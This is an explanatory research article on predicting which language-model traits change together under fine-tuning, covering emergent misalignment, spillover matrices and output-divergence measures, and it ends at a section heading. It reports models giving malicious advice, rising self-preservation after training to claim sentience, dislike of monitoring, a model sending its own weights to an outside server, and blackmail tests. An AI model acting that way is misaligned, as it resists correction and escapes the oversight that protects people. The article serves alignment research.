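# Measuring the distance between language model behaviors to predict which traits change together in fine-tuning

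## What does it mean for two model behaviors to travel together?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, then usually give it a much shorter second round of training, called fine-tuning, to teach it a skill or a manner. Fine-tuning often also changes behaviors that nobody intended to change, and since 2025 researchers have done a good deal of work on whether these side effects can be predicted. One idea is to measure how close two behaviors are before fine-tuning, on the guess that close behaviors change together.

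Much of this work was prompted by a side effect of training a model to write insecure code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program and the reply contained code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks, but its behavior also changed outside coding. In the replies that Betley and colleagues print, it suggests a hitman to a user who is fed up with their husband and points a bored user to the expired pills in the medicine cabinet. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The figure rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The group first reported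 the effect in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples.

Betley and colleagues tested the obvious explanations for this change, and none held up. Models trained on secure code did not show it. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user openly asked for it, such as for teaching purposes. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them but showed no broad malice, while the insecure-code models typically kept refusing. Helping with harm when asked and giving harmful advice unasked did not change together in these models, though the two seem closely related to a person.

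Training on data other than code can also produce the effect. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten quick ways to make money; its list began with robbing a bank. It is less clear how common the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently across two repeats of the training in only 2 of 12 open models. They also point out that the original eight questions were selected after the fact for showing interesting behavior, and that 48 questions fixed in advance gave a rate of 6%.

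In a milder case, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often, starting with GPT-5.1. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traced the habit to the reward signal used to train "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The signal accidentally favored creature words. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" above replies to the same problem without them. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as the mentions increased there, they increased by nearly the same relative proportion in replies without the prompt. Replies with these mentions then ended up in the example data for later fine-tuning, which made the habit even more common.

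Training on insecure code also produced a different behavior, malicious advice, whereas the goblins were a single verbal habit that spread beyond the setting where training had rewarded it. Both results surprised the people who did the training. Suppose training targets trait A. The practical question in both cases is whether we can tell, before training starts, which other trait B will change.

The alternative to predicting which traits will change together is to train the model first and test it afterwards, but those tests cover only what someone thought to include. OpenAI's first check of verbal tics included mentions of goblins because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked for them to be added.

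### Replies as probabilities

Ask a model the same question twice and it may answer differently. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying them along a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y* made of tokens *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on:

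*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*z*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*z*₂ | *x*, *z*₁) × *p*(*z*₃ | *x*, *z*₁, *z*₂) × …

For each prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over replies. A malicious-answer rate of 20% means that about a fifth of the coherent answers drawn from that distribution are malicious. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This number is usually tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

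Fine-tuning makes some replies more probable and others less probable, and two methods matter here. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make each token of a set of example replies more probable. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models on 24 traits in turn, using 50 examples per trait for SFT. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning and needs no example replies. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and the update makes the better-than-average replies more probable and the rest less probable. Hunter and colleagues drew eight replies per prompt and used the score for trait A as the reward.

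SFT and GRPO can have different side effects because SFT trains a model to imitate somebody else's text, including its tone, length and opinions, while GRPO selects among replies the model already produces. Neither method confines the change to trait A, because the same weights produce the replies to every other prompt.

### Scoring a trait

In this literature, a trait is a lasting tendency of a model that people can describe briefly and score in its replies, such as sycophancy, caution, power-seeking or concern for animals. Spillover is the change in trait B that results from training or prompting a model to show trait A.

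To score a trait, researchers ask the model the same set of questions, called probe prompts, before and after fine-tuning, so any difference in the replies comes from the model and not the questions. There are usually too many replies for people to grade, so a second language model, called the LLM judge, grades them against a written rubric. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the harm in each answer from 0 to 100 and used a similar judge to discard answers that made no sense.

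A single harm score doesn't show which traits changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions. In a typical pair, the largest difference in any behavior was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. Noise alone would produce a difference of about 0.07. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code led to no misaligned answers to the eight questions, but the rate of discriminatory answers rose 18% of the way from its original level to the maximum. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed with any dataset.

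So a useful forecast has to name the traits that will move. The usual way to grade such a forecast is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which asks whether two lists put the same items in the same order. Suppose a measure rates how close five pairs of traits are, and someone then trains each A and scores each B. The numbers here are invented:

| Trained trait A → affected trait B | Closeness | Rank | Spillover | Rank |
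|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy → agreeableness | 0.9 | 1 | +0.8 | 2 |
| Power-seeking → acquiring resources | 0.8 | 2 | +1.1 | 1 |
| Cooperation → honesty | 0.6 | 3 | +0.3 | 3 |
| Certainty → concern for animals | 0.3 | 4 | −0.2 | 5 |
| Risk-taking → neuroticism | 0.1 | 5 | 0.0 | 4 |

The ranks differ by one place in four of the five rows and match in the fifth, so the squared differences add up to 4. For *n* pairs, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A perfect forecast scores 1, a perfectly reversed one scores −1, and a useless one scores around 0.

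The value of ρ depends only on order, so changing the −0.2 to −2.0 would leave it at 0.8, even though the biggest side effect in the table would then belong to a pair that is fairly distant by the measure.

### A distance is not an effect

The distance between two traits is a different kind of thing from the effect of training one of them, so the last example reflects more than a quirk of the statistic.

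A distance is symmetric: A is as far from B as B is from A. Spillover has a direction. Hunter and colleagues found that training for spitefulness shifted a model's style of reasoning far more than the reverse. When they used the effect of B on A to forecast the effect of A on B, the forecast did tolerably for GRPO (ρ = 0.56) and poorly for SFT (0.18). Any symmetric measure has to give both directions the same forecast, so wherever the two differ it must be wrong about at least one. (Some measures that go by the name of distance are lopsided, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over the replies of one of the two distributions. But its lopsidedness depends on whose replies go into the average, which is a different matter from which trait gets trained.)

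Training one trait can either raise or lower another. A plain distance is never negative, so it can't show the direction of the change. It counts both opposite and unrelated traits as far from trait A, though training A might sharply reduce its opposite and leave an unrelated trait unchanged. Traits that are close also may not move in the same direction. Cooperation and agreeableness seem similar and go together in people, but Hunter and colleagues found that SFT on cooperation lowered agreeableness.

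Traits that change together can change by different amounts, and training on A can raise another trait more than A itself. A distance would naturally lead us to expect A to gain the most, because every trait is at distance zero from itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested this in an odd but clean setting in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain color, had it write out lists of numbers, trained a "student" copy on the numbers alone, and asked the student for its favorite color. With a vermilion teacher, the log-probability of the answer "vermilion" rose by 0.16, while that of "red" rose by 10.89. Across their settings, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait in 75.3% of cases.

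Distances can still be useful because measuring them doesn't require a training run. Hunter and colleagues made 240 runs, including some that only prompted the model, to fill in their tables of spillover. A reliable distance would make most of that work unnecessary. To find out whether a distance is reliable, researchers have to measure it before training the model, then compare it with the changes that training produces.

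Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this sort in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned two small open models on four behaviors, including mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation), which made 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default. The further a prompt moved it, the more the trained behavior stayed confined to that prompt, with a Pearson correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. In further experiments, moving a prompt closer to the default made later training spread more widely. These results give some reason to trust the measure, but it compares contexts rather than behaviors. It can help predict whether goblin mentions will spread beyond the prompt used in training, but not whether training on insecure code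 will also make a model malicious.

### Between models, or between traits

The same mathematics can compare two models or two traits within one model, and these uses are also easy to confuse. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) maps 552 language models. Each model's position is the list of log-probabilities it gives to the replies in a fixed collection of prompts and replies. Models from the same family, such as Qwen or Llama, are near each other on the map. A distance on such a map combines all the differences between two models, most of which have nothing to do with any one trait.

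But Oyama and colleagues also held the model fixed and changed the prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" moved models across the map in one systematic way, repeating the prompt moved them in another, and doing both came close to the sum of the two moves. To study spillover, we need the same kind of comparison, where we make one model show A, separately make it show B, and compare the two changes from the same starting point.

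Researchers have three broad ways of making that comparison, each needing a different level of access to the model. Output divergence compares the model's replies to the same probe prompts when it shows A and when it shows B. It needs the model's outputs and, in its exact form, the probabilities behind them. Judged similarity needs only descriptions of A and B. A language model reads them and rates how alike the behaviors are, or predicts what training will do, as Claude Opus 5.5 did for Hunter and colleagues. Internal overlap compares what A and B do to the model's internal state, so it needs access to the model's internals. It represents these effects either as directions in that state or as features, the many small components into which a tool called a sparse autoencoder splits it. OpenAI could look for a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o because it owns the model, but a customer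 who fine-tunes GPT-4o through OpenAI's service has only the outputs and descriptions.

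## How is joint change measured, and how much of it is there to predict?

Testing any of the three kinds of measure requires a large set of measured side effects, which Hunter and colleagues produced. Each time they made a model show one of 24 traits, they scored it on all 24. The results for each model and method form a spillover matrix, with one row per trained trait and one column per affected trait. The cell in row A and column B holds the change in trait B when trait A is trained. A full matrix has 552 cells, excluding the diagonal, where the trained and affected traits are the same.

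### Filling the matrix

Some of the 24 traits come from personality psychology, such as narcissism, neuroticism and agreeableness. Others reflect worries about AI, such as power-seeking, self-preservation and compliance with harmful requests. A few are habits of reasoning, such as sticking to a procedure even in an apparent exception. The group used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a small chat model from Alibaba; its base model, before the post-training that turned it into an assistant; and Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Besides SFT and GRPO, they used two methods that don't change the weights: a system prompt telling the model to show the trait, and a prompt containing eight examples of it.

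Each trait has at least 100 test questions, for a total of 3,683. The LLM judge, GPT-5.6-luna, first rates how much evidence a reply gives about the trait, from 0 to 100. If the rating is at least 50, the judge then scores the reply for the trait itself, also from 0 to 100. Without the first step, the judge would have to score replies that are unrelated to the trait, such as a soup recipe for power-seeking, and those scores would be noise.

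A question that touches several traits at once causes more trouble. If a question describes a colleague who stole credit for the user's work, a spiteful answer will probably recommend punishment too, so training for spite would seem to raise punitiveness even if the model had learned only spite. Hunter and colleagues cleaned their questions in five stages to limit this. They first checked that the judge gave no score to irrelevant question-and-answer pairs. They then wrote a high-trait and a low-trait reference answer for each question and scored both on every other trait's rubric. They removed questions whose two answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait, so a question that overlaps heavily with exactly one other trait can stay. A model rewrote the removed questions, and they kept the versions with the least overlap. Finally, they generated new questions to fill the gaps.

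### From scores to spillover

A raw difference in scores would treat a rise from 0 to 20 like a rise from 40 to 60, although the first model has begun to do something it never did before. Hunter and colleagues therefore convert each score *s* into a logit, which stretches the two ends of the scale:

logit(*s*) = ln[(*s* + 0.5) / (100.5 − *s*)]

The added 0.5 keeps scores of 0 and 100 finite. They average the logits over trait B's test questions and divide by σ, the standard deviation of B's logits across the original model and all the versions of it made with the same method. If *z* is the result, the spillover is

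*S*(A → B) = *z* of B after eliciting A − *z* of B in the original model

Suppose the score on every question about B rises from 20 to 40, and σ is 1.5. The logits are ln(20.5/80.5) = −1.37 before and ln(40.5/60.5) = −0.40 after. Dividing their difference, 0.97, by 1.5 gives a spillover of about 0.64. With the same σ, a rise from 0 to 20 would give 2.62.

Hunter and colleagues counted a run as failed and excluded it if it raised its target trait by less than 0.2 on this scale, which removed 24 of 240 runs. SFT failed to make either chat model noticeably more agreeable, or more caring about users or animals, perhaps because both already scored near the top. The SFT results therefore don't cover the side effects of training a chat model to be kinder, which developers often do.

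In the runs that worked, the average side effect was about a quarter the size of the intended effect (median ratio 0.27). Runs that changed the intended trait more also tended to change the other traits more (rank correlation 0.45). Some side effects were large. For example, SFT on certainty, meaning confidence beyond the evidence, lowered agreeableness by an average of 2.2 across the three models.

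In several cases, training a trait that a developer might want also raised one that nobody would want. SFT on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. SFT on claiming to be sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10. Training in rule-based ethics also raised self-preservation, by 0.57, and training in virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. Each of these effects was positive in all three models. Some are easy to explain afterwards. For example, a model that learns to go along with people may also go along with bad requests. It is harder to explain why training in virtue ethics would raise spitefulness.

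### What a forecast has to beat

Hunter and colleagues' successful SFT runs on the 24 traits leave 1,426 cells to predict. The group also calculated several forecasts that don't use distance, which provide baselines for judging whether a correlation of, say, 0.4 between trait distance and those cells is good.

| Forecast of SFT spillover from A to B | What someone has to train first | Rank correlation ρ |
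|---|---|---|
| Effect of A on B in the other two models | Trait A, in other models | 0.71 |
| Average effect on B of training the other traits | The other traits, in the same model | 0.58 |
| Effect on B of neutral data | Neutral data, in the same model | 0.34 |
| Effect of B on A | Trait B, in the same model | 0.18 |

(Prompting the model to show trait A, with no training, also reaches 0.58.)

The best forecast for one model is what happened to other models after the same training. This also holds for GRPO (0.63). Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found similar agreement when they followed a single trait across topics. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the same trait appeared in another, such as home repairs. They rescaled the rates with a transform that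 stretches the ends of the scale, much as the logit does. For each pair of fields, the results for all five models then lay close to one straight line. They also fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth from its rate in the training field. The median prediction accounted for 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy. In one exception, where the models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

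Agreement between models also gives a rough idea of how much there is to predict. The three SFT matrices in Hunter and colleagues' data correlate with each other at 0.69 on average. If two noisy measurements of one pattern correlate at 0.69, a perfect forecast of the pattern would correlate with either at √0.69, or about 0.83. The true ceiling would be higher if the models really differ and lower if they share errors, as they must to some extent because they had the same judge and the same 50 examples per trait. A forecast that correlates at 0.71 can therefore probably be improved, but nobody has measured by how much.

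### Shared drift

The forecast in the table's second row ignores trait A. To forecast the effect of A on B, it takes the average change in B over the runs that trained any other trait:

forecast(A → B) = average of *S*(A′ → B) over every A′ except A and B

This average, the shared drift, reaches 0.58, which is a problem for using distance to predict joint change. If almost any SFT makes a model claim sentience more often, then training on a trait far from sentience will do so too. A distance between A and B doesn't measure this drift, so it could be right about everything specific to the pair and still rank the cells in the wrong order. A fair test would subtract the drift from each column first, or show that the distance improves on a forecast that already includes the drift.

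In Qwen3.5-9B, the average SFT run raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered care for the user by 0.99. To see how much of this comes from fine-tuning itself, Hunter and colleagues also trained each model on three neutral datasets, built like the others but designed to bring out no particular trait. The same three traits moved in the same directions, by 0.15, 0.15 and −0.34. Across all traits and models, the neutral shifts had a correlation of 0.46 with the drift. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar effect in GPT-4o, which became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of SFT on harmless text written by people.

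Some of the drift may come from the model that wrote the examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the reference answers in Hunter and colleagues' study. In a side experiment with an earlier version of their tests, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary replies from three other models. When Qwen3-8B wrote the replies, Llama's traits moved toward Qwen's (correlation of 0.90). The match was weaker for GPT-4.1-mini (0.71) and no better than chance for Nemotron (0.38).

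### Why the drift points toward the base model

For each of the 24 traits, Hunter and colleagues compared the drift in Qwen3.5-9B with the gap between that model and its base model, and found a correlation of 0.88. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because both quantities start from the chat model's score, so a general pull toward the middle of the scale would make them agree to some extent. After they adjusted for the starting score, the correlation was still 0.72.

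The most obvious explanation for the drop in care for the user is that further fine-tuning undoes some of the effects of post-training. Post-training does shift traits in a consistent way. According to *The Personality Illusion* (2025), post-trained models score as more agreeable and less neurotic on self-report questionnaires than models without post-training. Losing some of that shift would look like reduced care for the user.

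*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes one explanation for why unrelated training undoes alignment, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024 and called elasticity. On this account, pretraining uses far more text than alignment does, so the pretrained behavior has a much stronger pull, and any disturbance lets the model revert to it. Models with deeper alignment are predicted to revert faster.

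*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a related result for SFT. It splits the change in a behavior at each step into a driving force from the new examples and a rebound force that opposes the model's current tendency. The rebound is stronger when the model strongly favors one side of a behavior and its replies on that side vary little. Because the rebound acts on strongly misaligned models as well as strongly aligned ones, it explains a move away from extremes better than a return to the base model. The 0.72 suggests that Qwen3.5-9B did more than move away from extremes.

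Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model drift toward its base model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models fine-tuned at length on multiple-choice questions and Python code kept roughly the level of misalignment they had at the end of post-training. Perhaps fine-tuning on code doesn't change an assistant's manner, while fine-tuning on another model's conversational replies overwrites it, but the results being compared also come from different models and tests.

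### Separating the trait from the training

A researcher who studies a single pair of traits can easily mistake drift for spillover. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) controlled for this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They used SFT to make five models write more warmly, which raised the chance of a wrong answer to factual and medical questions by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user had stated a wrong belief. They then trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and direct. Their error rates ranged from 13 points below those of the original models to 3 points above. Since the same training process did little harm with cold replies, the warm models' added errors seem to come from warmth.

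Reinforcement learning allows a neater control for drift, because the reward can be reversed. In *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba used GRPO to reward five small models for talking as if they had feelings and a will of their own. They trained a second set with the reward reversed and subtracted its test scores from those of the first. The first run changes trait B by *e* + *d*, where *e* is the effect of the rewarded trait and *d* is drift. If the reversed reward has exactly the opposite effect and the same drift, the second run changes B by −*e* + *d*, so the difference is 2*e* and the drift cancels. By this measure, the models that claimed feelings were less sycophantic on questions that invite sycophancy but answered less truthfully.

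### When the two directions disagree

Hunter and colleagues tested whether spillover ran equally in both directions because, if it did, a developer could train a model to be power-seeking once, see which harmless traits changed, and learn which harmless training to avoid. They forecast the effect of training trait A on trait B from the effect of training B on A. If training B had lowered A, they used a run that trained B downward instead, when they had one, and flipped the sign. They left out cases where A was already too near one end of the scale to move further.

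The low score for SFT (0.18) reflects some pairs in which training one trait changes the other much more than the reverse. Training a model to be honest and humble lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training it to be narcissistic lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training for spite raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spite by 0.12. Drift adds to this asymmetry because a trait that rises after almost any training shows a large effect from every partner, but training that trait may not have a large effect on them.

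This limits symmetric distances but doesn't rule them out. The best possible symmetric forecast for a pair is the average of its two directions. If the directions correlate at *r*, that average correlates with each at √((1 + *r*)/2), which is about 0.77 for SFT and 0.88 for GRPO, where *r* is 0.56. Both figures are rough because the formula is for ordinary correlations over a complete matrix. A symmetric distance could still beat every forecast in the table.

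There is a plausible reason for the greater symmetry of GRPO. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe each training step as a reweighting of replies. The step multiplies the probability of every reply by some factor ω, which averages 1 over the model's current replies. For any trait B that depends only on the prompt and the reply, the average score then changes by exactly the covariance between ω and B's score:

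change in B = Cov(ω, *s*_B)

George Price derived this equation in 1970 to describe natural selection, in which traits that accompany success spread whether or not they cause it. If GRPO rewards trait A and ω rises in proportion to A's score, the change in B is proportional to the covariance of the two scores. Covariance is symmetric, so rewarding B in the same way would change A in proportion to the same quantity. SFT lacks this symmetry because it pushes the model toward text from outside the model. The difference may explain why GRPO scored higher, but this is only a guess, because Soubki and colleagues did not test symmetry and Hunter and colleagues trained each trait on different prompts.

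The equation matched their experiments well. They rewarded a very small Qwen model for correct arithmetic on questions that each included a user's hint, and they tracked how much the model followed wrong hints. Their estimate of the total change differed from the measured change by less than 0.016. Calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the step, so the equation can account for changes after training but can't replace a distance for predicting them.

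### Do traits come in clusters?

If traits moved in a few large groups, a forecaster would need to know only which group each trait belonged to. Hunter and colleagues looked for such groups with factor analysis, which reduces many correlated scores to a few underlying dimensions. For each model, they analyzed 73 to 89 successfully trained or prompted versions, each scored on 19 traits. After they subtracted the average effect of each training or prompting method, three factors accounted for about half the variance.

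| Factor | Traits that rise with it | Traits that fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking, sycophancy, claiming sentience, acquiring resources | – |
| 2 | Agreeableness, care for the user, care for animals, virtue ethics | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| 3 | Honesty and humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | – |

The factors look much the same in all three models. On a scale where 1 means identical, each model's factors matched those of the other two at 0.92 or higher, compared with 0.58 for the top 5% of shuffled data. The number of factors is less certain. A standard test supported three for the Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but only one or two when applied to the ordinary SFT runs alone.

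A factor groups traits that rise and fall together across many runs, whatever those runs aimed at. It is weaker evidence for predicting spillover than it looks, because it does not establish that training one trait in the group raises the others. Self-preservation also belongs to no group, even though it is the worrying trait that harmless training raised most often.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found the same exception in a different kind of data. They scored 24 released models on 37 behaviors, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of correction. A single dimension accounted for 60.2% of the variance, and every behavior except self-preservation rose with it. They suggest that training one good behavior may improve others, but their data can't establish that. Released models differ in many ways, developers work on many good behaviors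 together, and models' scores on the single dimension correlated at 0.72 with an index of overall capability.

Clusters in questionnaire answers need even more careful interpretation. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people, and one dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models. This dimension had little to do with any one human trait. Models at one end agreed more readily with statements about having an inner life and less readily with statements that make the respondent look good. Two traits could therefore seem connected only because both questionnaires mention feelings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that models' answers also differ from their behavior, even on a questionnaire written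 for language models.

Training experiments are better evidence, and the best-known cluster concerns claims of consciousness. Ishikawa and colleagues report that Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on text in which the model claims to be conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a wish for lasting memory and autonomy, none of which the training text mentioned. The shift was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models. This result is consistent with the 1.10 rise in self-preservation that Hunter and colleagues measured after training models to claim sentience.

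In *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2026) trained models to make a related claim, that they were AGI (artificial general intelligence), and then gave them tools and tempting situations. The GPT-4.1 version averaged 5.35 on a score for worrying behavior, against 3.90 for a control trained not to make the claim. In both runs of one scenario, it sent its own weights to an outside server, which the control never did. For Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference from the control was within the margin of error. In a blackmail test, the GPT-4.1 control blackmailed much less often than the original GPT-4.1, so some of the gap between the two trained versions may come from training that made the control better behaved.

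### One run per cell

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model once. Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment shows how much otherwise matched runs can differ. When the hints in training were right half the time, one of three runs ended up following almost every wrong hint, and the other two did not. When the hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three did. A single run could therefore have shown a huge side effect or hardly any. A correlation over 1,426 cells can hold up despite a good deal of this random variation, but the result in a single cell may be due to chance. The effect of cooperation on harmful compliance is based on three runs, one in each model.

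The scores also depend mainly on one judge. When Claude Haiku 5.5 rescored 1,200 of the replies, the two judges agreed closely overall (ρ = 0.92), though agreement on individual traits fell as low as 0.69. The group compared the scores with human judgment only in spot checks, so any mistake common to both judges would remain in the scores.

The choice of traits also affects how well a measure scores. Power-seeking and self-preservation overlap by their nature, and Hunter and colleagues count such pairs alongside the surprising ones, so part of a measure's score can come from pairs that anyone would have guessed. The example replies also have features in common that a list of traits doesn't show, such as tone and length. SFT teaches these too, so some of the spillover from "cooperation" may come from them. A measure based on descriptions of the two traits would miss these features, while one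 based on actual replies might detect them.

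## Do differences between outputs on shared prompts predict joint change?

A system prompt can make a model's replies more cautious or more spiteful without changing its weights. The hope behind output divergence is that if two traits change the replies in similar ways when prompted, they will also change together when the model is fine-tuned for one of them.

### Turning a trait into a distribution

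Let *s*_A be a system prompt that asks for trait A and *s*_B one that asks for trait B. For each probe prompt *x*, the model then has three distributions over replies *y*:

- neutral: *p*₀(*y*) = *p*(*y* | *x*)
- trait A: *p*_A(*y*) = *p*(*y* | *s*_A, *x*)
- trait B: *p*_B(*y*) = *p*(*y* | *s*_B, *x*)

All three use the same weights and question, so any difference comes from the trait prompt. Researchers calculate the difference for each probe prompt and average the results.

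There is some evidence that these differences contain what a model needs to learn a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way of choosing training data with them, which Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced. The starting point is a collection of preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred reply *y*⁺ and a rejected reply *y*⁻. Each pair gets the score

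*w* = [log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*, *s*) − log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*, *s*)] − [log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*)]

The score is high when the system prompt *s* makes the model favor the preferred reply more than it otherwise would. The method adjusts the scores for length, keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a model, without the system prompt, to favor the preferred replies. The trained model showed the trait in *s* more than a model trained on randomly chosen pairs, even though the prompts in the pairs had nothing to do with the trait. This also worked when one model scored the pairs and a different model was trained on them. The experiment measured only the trait in the system prompt, not whether other traits changed with it.

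### Two kinds of divergence

The usual measure of how far apart two distributions *P* and *Q* are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) ln[*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)]

The sum runs over all possible replies. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is very large if *P* often produces replies that are almost impossible under *Q*. Swapping *P* and *Q* generally changes its value.

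The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes that dependence by comparing both distributions with their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so a few unusual replies can't dominate it. But this limit is a problem for long replies. A few hundred words from a model prompted to be spiteful are easy to tell from a few hundred words from one prompted to be cautious, and the same is true of most pairs of traits. Nearly every pair would then score close to 0.69, making the pairs hard to rank. Comparing the distributions one token at a time avoids this.

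There are too many possible replies to add up, so researchers estimate the KL divergence from a sample. They draw replies from *P*, calculate the log of the probability ratio for each, and take the average. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true value never is. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes a less noisy estimate. At each position in a sampled reply, it uses the exact divergence between the two complete next-token distributions, instead of only the sampled token, and then adds up the positions. The paper proves that this estimate has the same average and never a higher variance, and it takes no extra computation. It requires the probability of every possible next token under both prompts, so it can't be used with models that provide only text output.

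### Equal distances, opposite directions

Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's company, and the model has only three possible replies. The probabilities are invented.

| Condition | "Invest" | "Hold off" | "Ask an accountant" | KL from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Trait A, risk-taking | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Trait B, caution | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
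| Trait C, deference to experts | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

For risk-taking, the divergence from neutral is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2), which is 0.243 − 0.139 + 0, or about 0.10 nats. Caution and deference have the same divergence. Distance from neutral therefore does not distinguish the three traits, even though risk-taking and caution are opposites.

The output shift keeps the information that the distance loses. It is the list of changes in log-probability, ln[*p*_A(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)], with one entry per reply:

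- risk-taking: (+0.41, −0.69, 0)
- caution: (−0.69, +0.41, 0)
- deference: (−0.29, −0.29, +0.69)

Researchers compare two shifts using the cosine of the angle between them. They multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the product of the lists' magnitudes. A cosine of 1 means the shifts have the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite. Risk-taking and caution have a cosine of −0.87, while risk-taking and deference have one of 0.13. If these cosines predict spillover, training for risk-taking should lower caution and hardly affect deference.

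Directly measuring the divergence between two traits is better than measuring each one's distance from neutral, but it isn't enough to predict whether they change together. The JS divergence is 0.10 between risk-taking and caution and 0.05 between risk-taking and deference. The order is sensible, but both numbers are positive, and neither depends on where the model started. The cosine needs the neutral distribution as well as the two traits' distributions, but like JS divergence, it is symmetric.

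The example also shows how a small sample can mislead. Five replies drawn from the risk-taking distribution could easily be two "invest", two "hold off" and one "ask an accountant", which would give an estimated divergence from neutral of −0.12.

Zhao and Zhong compared output shifts this way in experiments with number lists. They subtracted the average shift over all the traits, which removes changes that every trait prompt causes, and gave less weight to outputs that were improbable to begin with. Across 12 settings, the correlation between the resulting similarities and the transfer between traits ranged from 0.28 to 0.72.

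### What distance from the start can forecast

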